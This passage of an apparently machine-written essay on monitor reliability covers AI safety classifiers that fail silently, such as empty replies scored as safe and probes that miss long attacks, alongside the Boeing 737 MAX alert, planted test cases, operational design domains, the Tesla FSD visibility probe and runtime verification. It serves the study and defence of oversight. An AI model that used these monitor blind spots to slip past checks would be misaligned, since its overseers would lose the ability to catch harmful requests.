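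The effect of an empty reply depends on the software that reads it. Leong's program converted empty replies to 1.0, the highest risk. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an earlier screening seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong at first suspected their training, but the strange result led to the discovery of the empty replies. If the program had converted them to "safe", all the harmful prompts would have passed, and the results would have looked as if there were no harmful prompts. Leong presents this case as hypothetical and has no data on how often operators use such a default.

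A higher token limit doesn't always solve the problem. When Leong repeated part of the screening with a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini rated harmless prompts correctly but gave no valid score for any of ten harmful ones. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a monitor failure. The system can then try again, block the request or pass it to a person.

### Monitors that are cut off

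A monitor can also work correctly and still have no effect, because a link before or after it is broken. Boeing's 737 MAX had such a fault in its "AOA Disagree" alert. The aircraft has a sensor on each side that measures the angle of attack (AOA), which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The alert was meant to light up on the pilots' display when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, which suggests that one of the sensors is faulty.

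In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what went wrong. In May 2015, Boeing told its software supplier, Collins, that the alert could appear when a sensor was giving no valid data, which made the alert meaningless. Collins solved this in July by making the software show the alert only when another instrument, the AOA indicator, was on the display. Boeing tested the change, found that the original problem was gone, and accepted the fix. But the indicator was optional, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft had one, so the alert could no longer appear on the rest.

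Boeing discovered this during tests in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the MAX. It put off the repair until 2020 and told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing's August 2018 manual for the airline Lion Air still described a working alert. When pilots saw no alert, either the sensors agreed or the alert could not appear, and the pilots' documents gave them no reason to suspect that it could not.

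In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor crashed, killing 189 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts the missing alert as one of three missed opportunities to find the faulty sensor before that flight. The case for calling the missing alert a cause of the crash is weak. Boeing maintains in *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that the alert was not a safety feature and that pilots didn't need it to fly safely. The FAA agreed that safety rules did not require the alert, but held that it had to work once it was part of the approved design. In *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* (2021), a letter with an accompanying statement, committee members explained that they had raised the matter as a failure of accountability, not a safety issue.

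The engineering lesson doesn't depend on that dispute. Boeing's 2015 test checked whether the change had removed the fault it was meant to remove, but nobody checked whether the alert still appeared when the sensors disagreed on an aircraft without the optional indicator.

AI developers can also leave whole activities unmonitored. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training runs it had not previously covered.

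### How often to test a monitor

Engineers in functional safety, which covers protective equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, have long worked with this problem. A shutdown valve stays open for years until it has to close in an emergency. If it gets stuck open, the plant runs normally and nobody notices. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. A valve that closes without reason is a nuisance, but people notice it at once.

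The standard remedy is a proof test, in which engineers trigger the protective function on purpose at regular intervals and check that it responds. Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the tests are T years apart. A failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average before a test reveals it. The average unavailability, the share of time during which the equipment would not respond, is then approximately

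λ × T / 2.

If the equipment fails 0.1 times a year, or once every ten years, yearly tests give an unavailability of 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5%. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.4%, although the equipment fails just as often. The approximation assumes that failures are rare within one test interval, that every test reveals any failure, and that repairs take little time.

AI monitors fit the formula less well than valves do, because their failures don't occur at a steady rate. Many follow a change the operator knows about, such as a model update or a new token limit, so the operator should test the monitor after every such change instead of waiting for the monthly test. Regular tests are still necessary for unannounced changes, such as a supplier altering its data format.

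### Heartbeats and planted cases

The simplest automatic check is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at fixed intervals to confirm it is running. A separate program raises an alarm if the signal stops, so a monitor that has stopped is not mistaken for one that has found no problems. But a heartbeat from the monitoring program alone would have missed most of the failures above. For example, the reasoning models with the 16-token limit answered every request, even when their answers were empty.

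Operators can find out how many requests went unchecked by comparing the number of valid scores with the number of requests. If 10,000 requests reach the system and the monitor returns 9,200 valid scores, 800 requests went unchecked. The request count has to come from a source other than the monitor, because the monitor can't count requests it never receives. Even a complete count doesn't show whether the scores are right. To test that, operators can insert known dangerous examples into the normal stream of inputs and check that an alarm arrives.

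| Failure | Heartbeat | Count of valid scores | Planted dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program has stopped | Detects it | Detects it | Detect it |
| Empty replies count as "safe" | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it |
| Data never reach the monitor | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it, if planted before the break |
| Alarms never reach anyone | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it, if someone checks the receiving end |
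| Confident wrong scores | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it, if the cases resemble the missed ones |

Airports have used planted cases for many years to test the screeners who inspect X-ray images of baggage. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a suspected threat, the software reveals that the item was artificial, and the screener inspects the bag again without it. The software records every hit and miss. It also makes threats appear more often, which helps because people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

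*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of images. Comparing screeners reasonably well required about 100 planted images per person, provided the images weren't too easy. With that many, about 70% of the variation in hit rates reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. Hit rates on planted images also predicted who would do better in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted cases can measure real detection ability, though it comes from human screeners at one airport, not software.

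A monitor for an AI system can be tested in the same way. The operator sends known attacks through the same route as real requests, counts the alarms, and makes sure that nothing acts on the planted requests. Suppose the monitor's recall was 90% in testing. The operator plants 20 dangerous cases and investigates if the monitor catches 15 or fewer. The number caught follows a binomial distribution, so if the true recall is r, the chance of an investigation is the sum of

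C(20, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(20 − k)

for k from 0 to 15, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. The table gives the results, together with those for a larger test that plants 100 cases and triggers an investigation at 84 or fewer.

| True recall | Investigation with 20 cases | Investigation with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (monitor still works as tested) | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
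| 70% | 76% | More than 99% |
| 60% | 95% | More than 99% |

Twenty cases are enough to detect a collapse in recall, but they will usually miss a drop from 90% to 80%. An operator who runs the smaller test every day should expect a false alarm about every 23 days, and can repeat the test with 20 new cases before acting on a bad result. A monitor whose recall is still 90% fails both tests only 0.2% of the time, while one whose recall has fallen to 60% fails both 90% of the time.

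The calculation assumes a fresh random sample of dangerous cases each time. If the operator plants the same 20 cases every day and the monitor gives the same input the same score, the result stays the same until something changes, so even one additional miss indicates a change. This makes a fixed set very sensitive to changes in the software, but it provides little evidence about recall on other cases, especially if the developers have used the set to improve the monitor.

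### Failures that planted cases miss

Planted cases test only for failures that affect similar cases. The attention probe for Gemini caught 90% of short attacks but missed 88% of long ones. If its operator planted 20 short attacks, the probe would pass the test above 96% of the time, no matter how many long attacks it missed.

Airports have the same difficulty. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. About a third showed visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for items projected into bags. A screener who learns to spot such flaws will get a good hit rate without getting better at finding real weapons. A classifier could do the same if the planted attacks all came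 from one old collection with a recognisable style.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of planted items representative of the threats screeners have to find. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its planted images each year. Operators of AI monitors can likewise plant new kinds of attack as they learn of them and vary the length, language and format, but they can't plant a kind that nobody has thought of.

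The proof-test formula gives a rough estimate of how much such gaps increase unavailability. Suppose dangerous failures again occur 0.1 times a year. Monthly planted cases reveal 90% of them, and only a thorough yearly review reveals the other 10%. The unavailability is then 0.9 × 0.42% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.9%, which is twice the figure for a monthly test that reveals everything. More than half of it comes from the 10% of failures that the planted cases don't resemble, and planting the same cases daily instead of monthly would not change that part.

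## Operational design domains: writing down the conditions of use

Planted cases reveal a failure only if someone has planted the right kind of case. Engineers can also write down the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD), and check during use whether those conditions still hold. If developers tested a person detector only in daylight, they can leave dusk out of its ODD, and an operator can then switch the detector off at dusk without needing to know whether it would fail.

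### From cars to aircraft

The concept comes from driving automation. SAE International, an engineering society, defines an operational design domain in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, region, time of day and features of the road or traffic. A system for motorway traffic jams might have a domain limited to divided motorways, dry weather and speeds below 60 km/h. Only systems at level 5, the highest of the standard's six levels of automation, have an unlimited domain.

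The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the concept to machine learning. Its current definition describes a domain as a set of operating parameters "together with the range and distribution" within which a component should work (quoted in Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*).

The word "distribution" adds a requirement beyond the range. Suppose a detector's domain covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, but 95% of its training images come from 40 metres. A flight at 22 metres is within the range, but the developers have hardly any evidence of how the detector performs there. EASA's definition also allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. For example, when a camera points straight down, the ground moves across the image at a rate proportional to speed divided by height.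 At the same speed, a drone therefore gets 2.5 times as much motion blur at 20 metres as at 50, so its domain could include a lower speed limit near the ground.

### A domain for a person detector

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center wrote an operational design domain for a detector that could one day help air taxis land. The detector looks for people on the landing pad in images from an onboard camera, and the aircraft must not land if the detector finds anyone. They tested it on a six-rotor drone. Following EASA, they set separate limits for the whole aircraft and for the detector.

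| Condition | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping areas of the airfield |
| Light | Daylight | No separate limit |
| Weather | Good | No separate limit |
| Brightness and saturation of the image | None | Fixed limits and comparison with training images |
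| Entropy and edges in the image | None | Fixed limits and comparison with training images |

The detector's limits are narrower because conditions that are safe for flying can still make detection harder. From higher up, for example, a person covers fewer pixels. Torens and colleagues chose the limits from the available training data and their engineering judgement, so the limits mark where they had reason to trust the detector, not where it starts to fail. "Good weather" has no numerical limit, so a person has to judge it.

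A domain for a car on public roads needs many more entries. The British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 provide a checklist for writing one. They group the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion).

### Conditions on the world and conditions on the data

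The first six rows of the table describe physical conditions, and the last two describe the images the detector receives. An aircraft can satisfy one group and violate the other. On the last of twelve test flights, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to imitate a fault. The drone flew at a height of 40 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, all within the limits, but its images were blurred.

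Three of the four image measures hardly changed. Two were brightness and saturation, averaged over all pixels. The third was entropy, which the researchers used in place of contrast and which measures how widely the pixel values are spread. The fourth measure, the share of pixels where a filter finds an edge (a sharp change in brightness), was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A simple minimum for this share would therefore have caught the fault, but the evidence comes from one artificial fault over one fairly uniform airfield. The normal range would be different over a forest or a snowfield.

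Limits on the image can also miss a change in the drone's surroundings. If the drone strays over a street, its pictures may have ordinary brightness and plenty of edges but show people among cars and trees, a setting absent from the training images. The limit on location, called a geofence, catches this case.

A more basic problem with written domains is that any list of conditions will be incomplete. Few people would think to include "no tape on the lens", for example. Developers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the task and its circumstances. If they could list everything that affects whether a person is recognisable in an image, they might not need a learned detector.

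The written domain for a person detector only has to state the circumstances for which the developers have evidence, not define what a person looks like. Even a short list can exclude many of the cases in which the detector works badly. It can't guarantee correct results within the domain, because the written domain, the training data and the inputs on which the model is correct are different sets. For what the list leaves out, EASA's guidance also calls for comparing new inputs with the training data.

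### The air-taxi monitor in flight

The German monitor checks the domain while the drone is flying. The detector processes up to 15 images a second and draws a box around each person it finds. Meanwhile, a first monitor reads the drone's position, speed and tilt from its flight controller and compares them with the limits. Satellite positioning measures height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor subtracts the terrain's elevation, taken from a stored map, to get the drone's height above the ground. If the position signal gives 130 metres and the map gives 95, the drone is 35 metres above the ground and inside the domain.

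A second monitor computes the four image measures. A "safety switch" combines the two results and treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if neither monitor detects a problem. An operator on the ground sees the camera image with the boxes and the state of each condition.

To find out whether the limits were useful, the researchers flew outside them on six of the twelve flights, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. The flights produced 6,993 images. The researchers chose 587 at random, labelled by hand the mannequins standing in for people, and measured how well the detector had done.

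| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the limits on height, speed and camera angle | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector clearly worked better inside the domain. The size of the gain depends on the test plan, though, since more flights at 80 metres would have made the first row worse. The table doesn't show which limit mattered most, or whether a limit of 60 metres would have done as well as 50. Even inside the domain, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, which is far too many if it alone decides whether to land.

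These figures describe the detector, not the monitor. The researchers applied the limits to the images after the flights and did not report how often or how quickly the monitor correctly recognised an exit. For height and speed, the monitor's performance depends mainly on the accuracy of the instruments. Its performance is much less obvious for conditions such as haze, which no instrument on the drone measures directly.

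### Learning to predict an exit

When engineers don't know where the limits should be, or can't measure the relevant condition during use, they can train a monitor using simulated failures. This redefines the domain from the conditions the designers had in mind to the conditions under which using the component doesn't endanger the system. The monitor predicts from a series of observations whether the system is about to leave those conditions. The method treats the system as a black box, so it doesn't need access to the neural network's internals.

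Suppose a car uses a camera to stay in its lane. The developers could proceed as follows.

1. They state a safety requirement, for example that the car stays within one metre of the centre of the lane.
2. They choose observations that the real car can make, such as its speed, its direction of travel, the time of day and the reading of its rain sensor.
3. They simulate thousands of drives in varied conditions. They label each moment "exit" if the car breaks the requirement within the next ten seconds and "safe" if it doesn't.
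4. They train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the most recent observations.
5. They simulate new drives and look for counterexamples, which are moments when the prediction was wrong.
6. They add the counterexamples to the training data, train the monitor again and repeat the test until it makes few enough errors.

The first version of the monitor might learn that heavy rain at high speed leads to an exit. Suppose that in the next round of tests, the car leaves its lane on a dry road while driving west at six in the evening, although the monitor predicted "safe". After more drives of this kind, retraining can add a branch to the tree for driving towards a low sun. A counterexample can also be a false alarm. If the monitor predicted an exit in light rain and nothing happened, the new data make it more likely to classify light rain as safe.

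The final test can come with a statistical guarantee. If the developers check n new, independent drives, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε. To keep this chance below δ, they need

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

drives. With δ = 5%, that means about 3,750 drives for a margin of 2 percentage points and 15,000 for a margin of 1 point. The developers can't reuse drives that they have already added to the training data, because the monitor has learned from them.

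Such a guarantee holds only for the mix of conditions in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the way sunlight scatters in a dirty lens, none of the 15,000 drives will contain that failure. The choice of observations also limits what the monitor can learn. Suppose glare makes the car fail on three in ten clear evenings, and the monitor receives only the speed and the rain sensor reading. Those inputs don't distinguish the good evenings from the bad ones, so more data of the same kind won't help. The monitor can only balance missed exits against false alarms unless the developers add another observation, such as the position of the sun.

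### Tesla's degradation detection

Glare is also central to an official investigation of a monitor already in use. Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to supervise. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection" system and sent it to cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

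In October 2024, NHTSA (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, the regulator upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto says is required before the regulator can pursue a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimated that the investigation covered 3,203,754 vehicles.

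In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. Investigators selected these cases because something had gone wrong, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the monitor warned drivers correctly. The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA about limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

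Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Tesla has been more confident in public. On an earnings call in April 2025, as NHTSA recounts, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. That would address only one of the three conditions, since fog and dust block the view itself. Tesla's detailed defence is hard to judge because much of it is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company argued that publishing the marked parts of its first reply would help competitors. A later reply is entirely confidential,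 according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla didn't immediately answer Bloomberg's request for comment when the regulator upgraded the case.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them amount to asking for a written domain and a test of the monitor meant to keep the system within it. Tesla has to list the visibility conditions in which FSD keeps driving, those in which it hands control back, and those it can't recognise. It must also give the monitor's thresholds, its counts of correct and incorrect detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. NHTSA also asks whether changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility led to more missed detections.

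The regulator also asked whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has no reason to expect FSD to leave its domain. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

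One request refers to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. But Electrek had not seen the document, and the title is weak evidence of its contents.

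Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and the "Radar Saves Us" document. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the regulator had closed the case or that Tesla had recalled the cars, so whether the monitor is legally defective remains undecided.

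### What happens after an exit

Detecting an exit is useful only if there is enough time to respond. The system can warn a person who is already supervising it, hand control to a person who has been doing something else, or bring itself to a safe stop. The table shows what each response might involve for a car at 108 km/h (30 metres per second). The ten seconds for a handover are the minimum that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives a driver before the car may begin to stop by itself. The other times are assumptions.

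| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises the exit | 1 s | 30 m |
| A supervising driver reacts to a warning | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| A driver who was not watching takes over | 10 s | 300 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s² | 7.5 s | 113 m |

If a supervising driver reacts to the warning and brakes, the car stops after 10 seconds and about 190 metres. A handover followed by braking takes 18.5 seconds and about 440 metres. Even if the car starts braking as soon as the monitor detects the exit, it needs about 140 metres to stop. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, none of these responses can prevent a collision with a stationary car that appears at the edge of the driver's view. The monitor has to predict the exit before the car enters the fog, or the car has to slow down while visibility still exceeds its stopping distance.

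Torens and colleagues suggest adding one or more warning levels before the final limit to give the pilot more time. If a drone climbs at 2 metres per second and its pilot needs five seconds to respond, a warning at 40 metres leaves just enough time before the 50-metre limit. However, with this extra margin, the monitor will also issue warnings on flights that would never have crossed the limit.

The driver must also notice the warning. According to NHTSA's July request, in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for Tesla's reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Drivers could plausibly take longer to notice a silent yellow symbol, especially when they are looking at the road, but the public documents contain no measurements of this.

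A safe stop isn't always available. A car that halts in a motorway lane in fog may cause the next collision, and a car with blinded cameras has to find the hard shoulder without them. An air taxi can hover only briefly. Torens and colleagues mention hovering and checking again, flying to another landing site, or asking a pilot for help. Their design relies on a pilot, who sees a warning light and a count of out-of-domain images from the last 30 seconds. The monitor isn't yet connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test an automatic response. The study also gives no times for a handover.

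The system also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If a drone hovers near a 50-metre limit, small movements could switch the detector off and on several times a second. A common solution is to use two limits, for instance switching the detector off above 50 metres and on again only below 47. Torens and colleagues also point out that frequent exits make a function unavailable much of the time. Its developers then have to improve the component, provide a fallback that works nearly as well, or permit its use in fewer situations.

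### A domain for the monitor itself

A monitor that checks a domain also works only under certain conditions. The drone's height monitor needs a correct stored map and an accurate position signal. If the map puts the ground ten metres too high, a drone at 55 metres appears to be at 45, and the monitor reports that the drone is inside the domain. The German study includes a written domain for the person detector but none for the monitors.

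The same gap exists for monitors of language models. Developers often report their test conditions, and some warn that the results apply only under those conditions. But no one appears to have published a complete operational design domain for such a monitor, with a range for each condition and a rule for what happens outside those ranges. EASA's guidance requires a domain for machine-learning components in aircraft, which would presumably include a learned monitor, but no comparable requirement seems to exist for a probe that monitors a chatbot.

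Writing one would not be difficult. For a probe that reads users' prompts, it might look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored model | One exact version, including any adapter | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Number format | bfloat16 | Read the server's settings |
| Input length | Up to 8,000 tokens | Count the tokens |
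| Conversation | A single prompt | Count the turns |
| Language | English or Spanish | Run a language detector, which can be wrong |
| Harmless traffic | Similar to the prompts used to set the threshold | Compare samples |
| Kinds of attack | Those in the test set | No direct check |

The length limit alone would have excluded the long prompts on which some of the Gemini probes failed. Software can check the first four rows for every request with very little computation. If one of them doesn't hold, the system can treat the probe's score as missing, not as "safe", just as the drone's safety switch stops relying on the detector at 60 metres. The objection about incomplete lists is strongest for the last row, because attackers choose what to send and have a strong incentive to send something the developers did not test.

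## Monitors that check their own stated assumptions

An operational design domain mostly lists conditions that software can compare with a limit, such as height or speed. Other assumptions concern the order and timing of events, for example that a camera lens stays clear for ten minutes after someone cleans it. *Runtime verification*, a branch of computer science, deals with such assumptions. Engineers write the assumption in a formal language and build a monitor from it, which reads the system's events as they occur and reports whether the assumption holds.

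### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has to give a verdict after observing only part of a run, so Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, allows three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every run that fits the observations has the required property, "false" if none does, and "?" if some do and others don't.

Suppose an inspection robot's lens must be cleaned within the first 10 minutes and must not fog up in the first 20. If the lens fogs up at minute 8, the monitor immediately returns "false". It can't return "true" until minute 20 has passed, because the lens could fog up at any time before then.

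### Earlier verdicts and a fourth one

The monitor can reach a verdict sooner if engineers give it an assumption about the system. For the robot, they might assume that the lens never fogs up in the first minute or within 10 minutes of a cleaning. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a requirement and an assumption of this form. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta developed the approach in 2019 for systems that move in discrete steps, and the 2024 paper extends it to continuous time.

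Let C be the set of complete runs that fit both the observations so far and the assumption. The monitor then reports one of four verdicts:

- *satisfied*, if C contains at least one run and every run in it meets the requirement;
- *violated*, if C contains at least one run and none meets the requirement;
- *unknown*, if some runs in C meet the requirement and others don't;
- *out of model*, if C is empty, which means that the assumption is false.

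The table follows one run of the robot.

| Minute | Event | Verdict without the assumption | Verdict with the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot starts | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4 | Someone cleans the lens | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 | Someone cleans it again | Unknown | Satisfied |
| 18 | The lens fogs up | Violated | Out of model |

When the lens is cleaned at minute 12, the assumption rules out fog until minute 22, so the monitor reports success eight minutes early. The lens fogs up at minute 18 anyway, so both the assumption and the verdict were false. Without that cleaning, the verdict at minute 18 would have been "violated", because the assumption allows fog 14 minutes after a cleaning.

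The fourth verdict is necessary because when C is empty, "every run in C meets the requirement" and "no run in C meets it" are both trivially true, so a monitor that didn't test for this case could report either "satisfied" or "violated". Cimatti and colleagues prove that only "out of model" can replace either of those verdicts, and that "out of model" is final. After an "out of model" verdict, someone has to correct the assumption and reconsider the verdicts that relied on it.

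An assumption can also replace a missing sensor. Suppose the robot can't detect fog, and someone cleans the lens at minutes 1 and 11. The assumption rules out fog until minute 21, so the monitor reports "satisfied" at minute 11 without any information about the lens. But the monitor can't detect when this assumption is wrong, because only fog could prove it wrong and the robot can't detect fog.

Missing data create the same risk. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) describes a monitor that checks that a processor's last three load readings add up to at most 15. The first reading is lost, and the next two are 4 and 5. If the monitor assumes the lost reading was between 1 and 5, the sum is at most 14, and it can report that the load stayed within the limit. If the lost reading was really 8, the sum was 17,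 but the monitor can't detect the error from the data. A fourth reading of 7 brings the sum to 4 + 5 + 7 = 16. This violation is certain even if the assumption is false, because the sum no longer includes the lost reading.

### Checking a component's environment

Engineers can often prove that a software component works correctly if its surroundings behave in a certain way. They write this as an assume-guarantee contract, A ⇒ G, where A is the assumption about the environment and G is what the component guarantees in return. They can prove the contract before release, but they can't prove A, because they don't yet know what the component will be connected to. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a monitor for A, so that the specification becomes

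(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm).

Sokolsky and colleagues used the example of a program that calculates the distance travelled from satellite positions. The program assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that latitudes lie between −90 and 90, and that times never decrease. They compared two versions of the program, one that reads a number at a time and one that reads a line at a time, and considered two changes to the input.

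| Change to the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds the altitude to each line | Wrong result, repeated alarms | Correct result, no alarm |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result, no alarm | Wrong result, no alarm |

The lines "100 52.5 13.4 34" and "110 52.6 13.5 35", where the last number is the new altitude, show how the alarms arise. The first version reads the altitude 34 as the next time, which is earlier than 100, and then reads 110 as a latitude. Both values break the rules. The second version reads only the first three numbers of each line, so it ignores the altitude. But when the line breaks disappear, all the points are on one line, so it reads only the first point and computes a distance of zero.

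The monitor raises no alarm because it is built into the program and receives only the numbers that the input library passes on. The three numbers it gets are valid, and it has no information about the skipped ones. Sokolsky and colleagues could verify that their monitor raises no alarm when the input satisfies the assumption, but not that every violation leads to an alarm. They suggest recording the number of points at the end of the file, which would reveal the loss just as comparing valid scores with requests reveals unchecked requests. Monitoring inside the library would also work, but it requires detailed knowledge of how the library operates.

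### ModelPlex and the limits of a safety proof

Engineers can also prove safety for a physical system, but what they prove safe is a mathematical model of it. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) points out that renaming a bouncing-ball model "car" and proving it safe does not make any actual car safer. Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex to check during operation whether the real system still behaves like the model.

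The method begins with a proof of the form

A → [α]P,

which means that if condition A holds at the start, the safety condition P holds after every possible run of the model α. During operation, the monitor takes two measured states, ω before a step and ν after it, and checks whether the model could have moved from one to the other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, writes this check as

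(ω, ν) ∈ ⟦α⟧.

If the check succeeds and ω satisfied A, the proof also covers ν. The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives the formula for the check from the model and proves the formula correct.

Platzer's example is a ball that someone drops from a height H. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that its height always stays between 0 and H. If x and v are the ball's height and velocity before a step, and x⁺ and v⁺ are the values afterwards, the main part of the check is

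2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, here rounded to 10 m/s². A ball dropped from 5 metres is moving down at 6 m/s when it reaches 3.2 metres. The left side is 20 × (−1.8) = −36 and the right side is 0 − 36 = −36, so the check succeeds. The ball hits the ground at 10 m/s, and a real one might bounce back at only 8 m/s. The left side is now 0 and the right side is 100 − 64 = 36, so the check fails.

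This ball will rise to only 3.2 metres, well below the limit. The alarm therefore means the proof no longer applies, not that the ball is in a dangerous state. Platzer notes that a real ball fails the check even if the monitor allows for measurement uncertainty. The right response is to prove safety again for a model in which bounces can lose speed.

ModelPlex also checks each command from a system's controller before it reaches the motors or brakes. If the model doesn't permit the command, the system runs a safe fallback instead. The controller can be a neural network, because nobody has to verify how it works internally. Departures from the physical model are harder to guard against, because the monitor can detect them only through their effects. If a road is more slippery than the model allows, the check can fail only after the car has started to slow down less than expected.

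*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can't fully measure. In both versions, the guarantee covers only the condition P that the engineers chose. For example, if the model leaves out a window, a ball can pass every check and still break it.

### Safety performance indicators

Some assumptions are about rates, so no single event can prove them wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a given use. It also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If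 the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise the argument.

One example in that article is a limit of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. If a fleet has driven 10 million kilometres and the true rate is exactly at the limit, there is about a 10% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident doesn't necessarily mean the rate is above the limit. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%, so a second incident would be good evidence that the claim is false. Such an SPI therefore needs data from the whole fleet, whereas a runtime monitor can act on a single vehicle.

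The assumed rate of a hazardous event can be far too low, as it was for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that the expected rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. If the expected rate had been correct, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 74,000.

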